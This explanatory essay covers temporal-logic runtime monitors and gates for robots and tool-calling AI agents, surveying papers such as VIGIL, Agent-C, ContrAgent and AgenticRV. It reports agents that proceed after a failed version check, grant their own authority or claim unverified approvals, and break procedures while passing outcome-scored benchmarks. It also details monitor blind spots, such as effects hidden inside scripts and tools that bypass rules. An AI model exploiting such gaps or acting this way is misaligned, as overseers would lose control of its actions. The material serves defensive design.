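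Language models could write formulas for people who find this hard. Researchers built specialised translators such as DeepSTL in 2022 and NL2TL in 2023, but more recent projects mostly use general-purpose models and supplement them with other methods. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) breaks a requirement into a hierarchy of smaller parts before translating it, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines compact language models with symbolic reasoning.

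*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) evaluates models on 15 requirements from PURE, a collection of real requirements documents. These cover what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must follow or precede something else. The researchers wrote a reference formula for each requirement beforehand. They focused on cheaper models such as GPT 5-mini, Gemini Flash and Llama because an engineering team would query them often, and because a company with confidential data can run Llama on its own computers.

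A test of this size can reveal typical mistakes, but it can't establish how reliable a model is. Even a model that translated all 15 requirements correctly could have a true error rate of up to about 18%, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. The score also depends on the reference formulas. If the requirement is that the robot waits until the operator confirms, one expert may write "until" and another "weak until", and a model can lose a point for choosing the more sensible reading. Results for cheaper models are also weak evidence of how the strongest models would do, but even a stronger model can't determine the intended meaning from an English sentence that leaves it open.

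Other researchers agree that somebody has to check a language model's output. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that translation by language models needs accurate human supervision. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, wants language models to draft specifications and formal tools to generate the monitors. He cites work by Cohen and Peled in which a model drafts a monitor from plain English and repeatedly revises it after checks. He still thinks no specification from a model should be accepted without checking.

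Human supervision is a weak safeguard if the supervisor only reads the formula, because people tend to approve wrong specifications. In the 2026 evaluation, each model also explains its formula in English, which makes review easier. However, a model that has seen the original requirement may describe what the formula was supposed to mean instead of what it actually means. It would be safer to generate the explanation from the formula alone, either with fixed rules or with a model that hasn't seen the requirement.

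Here is a plausible translation of "the robot must never move until the operator confirms":

always (¬execute until confirm)

The formula forbids the robot ever to move. "Always" applies the inner part at every position, including the one where the robot executes, and with one event at each position, the inner part is false there. A reviewer could easily miss this because the formula is well formed, a trace can satisfy it, and it resembles the English sentence. Running the trace *request, confirm, execute* through the monitor would reveal the error.

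### Checking the specification itself

Whoever writes a rule should therefore collect some traces that should pass and some that should fail, and run the monitor on them all. The traces are most useful in pairs that differ by a single event, such as *request, confirm, execute* and *request, confirm, revoke, execute*.

A program can also generate traces. Given two candidate formulas φ and ψ, it searches for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, and the author decides whether that trace is acceptable. For the short and exact versions of the single-use rule, it could return *confirm, execute*. Judging a trace is easier than comparing formulas, and Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing people example runs next to a specification. But if every candidate formula overlooks the same case, no generated trace will reveal it. A trace also contains only the events that somebody thought to name, so if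 the log has no event for a person entering the aisle, no trace can show that the rule doesn't cover people.

Counting how often each rule applied exposes vacuous passes, but it doesn't show whether the rule is right. For example, the version of the confirmation rule that requires only eventual confirmation applies to every request, but it is still the worst reading of that rule.

Rules can also contradict each other. A satisfiability checker, such as the one in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, looks for at least one behaviour that meets all of them. If none exists, no system can comply. If one exists, a system may still be unable to comply, because that behaviour may depend on events the system doesn't control. For example, suppose the single-use rule is combined with a rule that the robot must move away within a second when a load starts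 to fall. A run in which no load ever falls satisfies both rules, so the checker can report that they are consistent. Even if the engineer requires a falling load, a run in which the operator confirmed a trip just before the fall satisfies both, but the robot can't count on that confirmation. Realizability is the stricter condition that the system can comply whatever its surroundings do, and these two rules fail it.

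Replaying old logs tests a monitor on real data before anyone depends on it, and quickly exposes false alarms, missing fields and clocks that disagree. If a monitor raises no false alarm in 300 representative normal runs, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1% per run, because at a rate of 1% the chance of no false alarms would be only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Logs without accidents can't show whether the monitor would have caught one. Replay also can't show what happens after a gate blocks an action, because the robot in the log carried on.

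Engineers can also use logs to choose thresholds. Suppose they record the longest delay between confirmation and movement in each of 99 normal runs and set the limit to the largest. If the next normal run comes from the same conditions, its longest delay is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the probability that it exceeds the limit is at most 1%. This method controls only false alarms, so the designer has to derive the safe limit from the hazard. For example, if operators have always tolerated delays of 20 minutes, the logs will give a limit of about 20 minutes, even if many people can enter the aisle in that time.

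Specification mining infers whole formulas from data, as Raha and colleagues did when they separated good drives from bad ones. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) studies how to learn LTL formulas from uncertain demonstrations. Mining can suggest a rule that nobody had written down, such as that the robot always lowers its load before it turns. But the regularities it finds may be requirements, habits or coincidences. If all the recorded trips took place in daylight, "execute → daylight" fits the data perfectly. If operators routinely let one confirmation cover two trips, a miner that treats those runs as good examples will learn a rule that permits stale approvals.

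## Properties for AI agents that call tools

In an AI agent, a language model chooses which software tools to call, for example to search a customer database, issue a refund or restart a server. Other software runs each call and returns the result, usually as text, and the model then chooses its next call. A monitor between the model and the tools can work as a gate, because a call has no effect until the monitor passes it on.

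The confirmation rule needs few changes to fit an agent that calls tools. "The robot moves" becomes "the agent issues a refund", and the rule can still require an earlier approval, a recent one, or one for the same action. But the monitor reads tool calls and their results instead of speeds and distances, and many of the facts it needs exist only as text.

### Calls, results and text

An agent can read a file with a shell command, with a dedicated tool, or through one field of a larger request, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIGIL*. Their monitor, also called VIGIL, converts each call to an event with a fixed format that records the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a limited part of its output. A rule about reading files then needs only one name for the action, however the agent reads them.

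This conversion can't recover steps that never appear as calls. In one run, the agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between the two steps, but both happened inside the script, so the monitor received a single call and missed the violation.

A rule also has to distinguish a call from its result. The instructions for a set of Databricks tools require the agent to stop if the command-line program is missing or too old. In a test with stand-ins for the real programs, the agent checked the version, got a result that didn't meet the requirement, and continued anyway. This run would satisfy the rule "check the version before deploying", so the rule has to require that the check succeed.

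When a fact exists only as text, the monitor needs a classifier or a word list to detect it, and mistakes in detection lead to mistakes in applying the rules, as with learned predicates on images. Errors can also add up over several messages. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule against sending a company's confidential information to an outside service. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing such information and another 0.25. If the monitor applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message, it treats both as harmless and lets the agent send the service a text based on both.

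If the two are independent, the probability that at least one of them is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59. Without that assumption, it can be anything from 0.45 to 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound that holds however the facts depend on each other, and compare only this bound with the threshold. As a result, the gate sometimes blocks an action whose true risk is below the threshold.

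### What counts as evidence of approval

Suppose an agent writes "the customer has approved the refund" and then calls the refund tool. The customer may not have approved it, because the model may have misread the conversation, invented the approval, or copied the claim from a document written to mislead it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore doesn't treat a model's statement as evidence of approval. In one of the paper's tests, the agent put a claim of approval into the text of its request, and the gate still blocked the request. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies the same principle to the subgoals that an agent sets itself during a long task. The agent gains no new permissions from the way it describes a subgoal.

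The approval event should come from a component that the agent can't control, such as the screen where a person presses the approve button. It should record the approver, the task, and the approved action with its arguments.

A monitor that doesn't record who caused each event can miss an agent approving its own actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that tested a monitor on an agent that plans medical evacuations. One rule allowed the agent to release a patient's record only after somebody had granted the authority. But the agent had access to the tool for granting authority, so it could satisfy the rule by itself. The researchers then made the monitor record who caused each event and count only approvals from someone other than the agent.

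### Rules about one call and rules about history

AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, builds each rule from a trigger, a predicate and a reaction. For example, when the agent is about to delete a file (the trigger), a rule might check whether the file is outside the project folder (the predicate) and ask the user if it is (the reaction). According to Li and colleagues, AgentSpec can express some temporal triggers, but it evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the triggering action and can't search the rest of the trace for evidence.

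Zhu and Wang give two traces that show why this matters. The agent is repairing a failed software release, and the policy allows each of these steps on its own:

- Safe: select an unreviewed version, record a review, send customers to that version
- Unsafe: select an unreviewed version, send customers to that version

The last call is the same in both, so only a check with memory can distinguish them.

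*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, whose rules relate a call to earlier calls and to the data the tools store. One rule comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The agent may look up an order only if it has already found a customer by email address, the order exists, and that customer owns it. The ownership condition prevents a customer who has identified themselves correctly from reading somebody else's order.

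This rule is stricter than the written policy, which also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode. As printed, the rule would block customers who do so from seeing their own orders. The email lookup is also weak evidence of identity, because it shows only that the person in the chat knows the owner's email address. The policy accepts this evidence, and a monitor that enforces the policy can't make it stronger.

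Agent-C checks a call while the model is still writing it. It uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, to test whether the call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again until the call complies or the model runs out of permitted attempts. Agent-C can have an open-weight model redo a single argument, but it has to request a new call from a commercial model.

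On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the tool-use policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. For open-weight models, average compliance was 38% without a guard, 74% with DynaGuard (a language model that judges the agent's output), 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

A gate that enforces a rule should reach 100% compliance with that rule, so these scores measure the enforcement more than whether the rules capture the written policy. A gate could also reach 100% by blocking everything, so the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

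### Rules that follow a value

VIGIL's rules can require two calls to concern the same value. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that processes video from a car's dashboard camera to find moving objects. The agent estimates the camera's own motion, uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background, and passes on the result. The policy requires it to validate such intermediate results before using them:

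for every x: always (use(x) → previous once validate(x))

In a run based on a real recording, the agent validated only the final output. Every call looked normal and the output passed its format check, but nothing had checked the motion estimate. A rule without x would accept any earlier validation, even one of a different file.

If x is only a file name, the agent can validate the file, overwrite it and then use the new contents, and the names still match. An approval has the same problem when its identifier omits part of what the person approved.

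Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs that they had labelled, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent (which restricts the tools and arguments an agent may use), and with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run:

| System | Violations detected (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 5 |
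| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, although the paper's abstract gives it as below 10%. Some of the false alarms came from errors in VIGIL's rules, which a language model drafts from the written instructions. In one case, the instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the draft left out "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

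AgentSpec scored low here, but its score depends on the kind of violation. On SafeAgentBench, where a single action usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec detected 93.1% of violations and VIGIL detected 94.4%. All these figures for AgentSpec come from developers of competing systems, who also had to write or adapt its rules.

### Contracts with assumptions and guarantees

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, a contract can assume that a policy service supplies valid refund limits and require the agent to stay within them. If something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the service or the agent was at fault. The paper's system, ContrAgent, expresses both parts in a version of LTL for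 finite traces, where the atomic propositions are tests on arguments and counts.

One of their guarantees amounts to

(¬refund until approval) ∧ always (refund → amount ≤ $42)

The gate blocks a $50 refund even if the agent has an approval. But one approval permits any number of later refunds of up to $42 each, unless another contract limits their number. The guarantee also uses "until", so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours ends in a violation. Another rule in the paper avoids this by using "weak until".

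ContrAgent can also enforce some response properties. If the agent must call a certain tool immediately after a trigger, the gate sends the agent this requirement and rejects every other call. The gate can't force the agent to make the required call, so the session may end without it.

The main test used SOPBench, in which an agent follows written procedures in seven customer service settings, such as a bank and a library. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per setting:

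| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of the model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks with ContrAgent, because a gate can't make a weak agent more capable.

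The 98% may overstate how much of the procedures the contracts cover. When the researchers replayed recorded violations from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of all the violations and 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the missed violations to requirements that no contract covered, rather than to errors in evaluating the predicates. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

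Xiao and colleagues also used contracts to grade recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. τ²-bench scores an agent by the final contents of a database, so an agent can pass while breaking the procedure. In 97–99% of the runs that Claude 3.7 passed, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. The share of tasks that it completed in all four attempts without a violation was therefore zero. That share rose to between 19% and 59%, depending on the setting, when the researchers left out this one rule. A total count of violations is therefore of little use unless it separates breaches of format from unauthorised changes.

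These contracts cover only rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They cannot check whether a customer agreed to a change, because that depends on what the customer wrote. The study reports no compliance rate for asking the user to confirm, and high compliance with the other rules is not evidence that an agent asks for confirmation before it acts.

### Two monitors for one agent

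Ferrando's AgenticRV connects several monitors to the same agent. Adapters record events where the agent calls tools or communicates with other programs. Each monitor receives only the fields it needs and can use its own specification language. Where an adapter can hold a call back, AgenticRV collects the monitors' verdicts before it releases the call. In the experiments, a rejection from any one monitor blocked the call.

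The example agent responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, creates a checkpoint (a saved state to return to), applies a remedy that may destroy data, and sends a report to an outside recipient. One monitor checks this formula at each step:

(remediate → (once[0,6] approval ∧ once[0,3] checkpoint)) ∧ (report → ¬secret)

The limits are measured in monitor steps, so they have the usual drawbacks of using events as a clock. Each attempted tool call is one step and each successful completion is another. *Approval* and *checkpoint* become true only when the call succeeds, whereas *remediate* and *report* are true when the agent attempts the call. Ferrando chose the limits of six and three to test the monitor and did not base them on the needs of a real incident team.

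The following run shows what these limits permit:

| Step | Event | Age of approval | Age of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval completed | 0 | |
| 2 | Checkpoint attempted | 1 | |
| 3 | Checkpoint completed | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Remediation attempted | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Remediation completed | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | Second remediation attempted | 5 | 3 |

Both attempts pass, so one approval can cover two remediations. A third attempt at step 8 would violate both limits. If each remediation needs its own approval, the formula must also limit each approval to a single use.

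The other monitor is ordinary code that compares each report's destination with a list of permitted addresses and searches the text for a fixed string that stands for a secret. The temporal monitor receives only a label from the application indicating whether the report contains a secret, not the destination or the text.

Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 tool calls, 28 of them safe and six unsafe. Each monitor on its own handled the unsafe calls as follows:

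| Unsafe call | Temporal monitor | Report monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Remediation without approval | Blocks | Allows |
| Remediation with an approval seven steps old | Blocks | Allows |
| Report to an address not on the list | Allows | Blocks |
| Report with a secret | Blocks | Blocks |
| Report with a secret, wrongly labelled harmless | Allows | Blocks |
| Report with a secret, followed by a harmless report | Blocks | Blocks |

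Without a monitor, the agent executed all six unsafe calls. With either monitor alone it executed two, and with both it executed none. No combination blocked a safe call. Ferrando constructed these cases to show that each monitor catches something the other misses, so the results are not rates that a company could expect in use. The experiment did not use a language model. In a separate demonstration, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, completed one run in each of four scenarios, and the gate made the intended decisions.

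The temporal monitor also matched an independent implementation of the formula on every sequence of up to four events. It gave the intended results in tests of the limits, with approvals up to eight steps old and checkpoints up to five. These tests suggest that the monitor implements the formula correctly, but they can't show that six steps is a sensible age limit for an approval.

### What an observation must retain

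A monitor usually receives less than the full trace, either to save time or because passwords and customer data shouldn't reach it. Ferrando gives a condition for when this is safe. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a trace τ, and b(τ) the correct answer for that trace. The observation is sufficient if, for any two traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

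The monitor must be able to distinguish traces that need different answers. It can't do this for the confirmation rule using the warehouse robot's current sensor readings.

Suppose the agent may send a report on an incident only after somebody has approved that incident. If the observation omits the incident, the monitor can make the same mistake as with the pallet and the drum of solvent.

Ferrando tested this with an agent whose approval tool ran locally and whose reporting tool used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The agent made eight requests to send a report, six unsafe and two safe:

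| What the temporal monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Local and MCP events, with the incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident | 1 | 0 |
| Only MCP events, with the incident | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, the monitor allowed a report on one incident because of an approval for another. In the third, the monitor never received the approvals, so it blocked even approved reports. A gate that rejects actions whenever it lacks evidence avoids unsafe ones, but it can make the agent useless.

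The observation can leave out some information. If a trusted program checks the approver's password, the monitor needs only the result and the incident it applies to. But whoever changes the filter has to check the condition again. Under a limit of six steps, for example, filtering out diagnostic calls has the same effect as discarding the robot's battery readings.

### Rejected attempts and completed effects

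Suppose a monitor checks that the agent never requests a remediation without approval. The agent requests one without approval, and the gate blocks it. The request still took place, so the verdict "violated" is correct and permanent. If the gate blocks every call while the verdict is "violated", it will also block a later remediation that has a valid approval.

This behaviour can be right if one violation should end the task. Otherwise, the gate has to check whether u followed by x is acceptable, where u is the sequence of effects that the agent has completed and x is the effect it now requests. After a rejection, u stays the same, so the agent can obtain the missing approval and try again. In Ferrando's tests, the gate accepted a harmless report after it had rejected one containing a secret.

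Resetting the monitor after each rejection would also let the agent continue, but it would erase the monitor's record of approvals and revocations. ContrAgent instead removes only the rejected call from the trace that it monitors. The monitor then can't check a rule such as "stop the agent after three rejected refunds", because the trace no longer contains the rejected calls. A second monitor that keeps all attempts can check such a rule.

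AgenticRV keeps rejected attempts in the trace and counts them as steps. If the agent makes three rejected calls after a checkpoint, the checkpoint is four steps old at the next attempt, and the gate refuses the remediation. The agent then has to create a new checkpoint, even though nothing has changed since the old one.

Even a correct gate prevents unsafe effects only if every effect passes through it, a rejection actually stops the call, and the gate finishes with one call before it decides on the next. Ferrando proves that under these conditions, the completed effects stay acceptable if the gate rejects every effect that would break the rule.

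### Rules about place, time and text

Some policies depend on several kinds of fact. In the simulation by Kekatos and colleagues, an aircraft with a protective medical marking must not carry non-medical material across the front line. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the line, amends the load list and sends the aircraft. Each call is permissible on its own. In the load list, the load-type field still contains "cargo", and ammunition appears only in the free text. To refuse the last call, the monitor has to check where the aircraft is going, keep a record of the marking and interpret the free text.

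The rules about location apply to data as well as aircraft, and the monitor's graph, a map of points and connections, includes both terrain and computers. A rule is broken as soon as an open connection could carry a patient's record to a forbidden computer, even before the record moves. A landing site 2.5 km from a threat can be acceptable because hills screen it, while a site 3 km away along an open path is too close. A threshold on distance alone could not accept the first site and reject the second.

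Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine runs that violate the policy and nine that comply. The table shows how many violations got through when the monitor checked only some of the rules:

| Rules checked | Violations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Place, time or text alone | 78% |
| Place and time | 56% |
| Time and text | 44% |
| Place and text | 33% |
| All three, with uncertain cases sent to an operator | 11% |
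| All three, with uncertain cases refused | 0% |

The monitor refused no calls in the compliant runs. The researchers also built a control in the style of AgentSpec that judged each call without any history. The control let 67% of the violations through and disrupted 33% of the compliant runs. Because it was their own imitation, these results don't measure AgentSpec itself.

Even zero mistakes in nine runs is compatible with a true error rate of about 30%. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variations, and the full monitor again made no mistakes. But these variations came from seven families of cases that the researchers had designed around their own rules. The monitor checked text against a fixed list of words, so a load list that described the ammunition differently would have passed.

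The variations did reveal a fault in the monitor. When the agent opened a data connection, the monitor searched for the approval under the wrong name, so it refused all 33 compliant runs of that type. The handwritten runs had missed this fault because none of them included an approval before such a connection.

The researchers also measured how much the gate hindered the agent's task, using a scripted planner that chose the fastest destination and ignored the release rules. Over 400 episodes, the gate reduced violations from 77% to zero and deliveries from 100% to 85%. In the 60 episodes without a delivery, the planner could reach no permitted destination, so failure was the correct outcome. With Llama 3.2 3B as the planner, the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode even when nobody tried to mislead the model. The model could try again after each refusal, but the extra calls take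 time.

### Tools that bypass a rule

Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a patient record in a forbidden place without triggering the monitor's check. One created records, one copied them and one summarized them. The rule about where records may go was correct, and the monitor evaluated it correctly, but the rule covered only the tools that its writers associated with releasing data.

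They found the three gaps in different ways, one of them when a live agent happened to call the tools in an unexpected order. They then wrote a test that uses every tool that can store a record to try to store one in a forbidden place, and requires the monitor to refuse each attempt. All five tools now pass. The test has to run again whenever somebody adds a tool, because a new tool can open a gap even if the rules stay the same.

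Such a test works only if the designer can list the tools that produce the effect. An agent that can write and run its own scripts can store a file in many ways, and the monitor may see only the call that starts the script. The restriction then has to apply where the effect occurs, for example in file system or network permissions.
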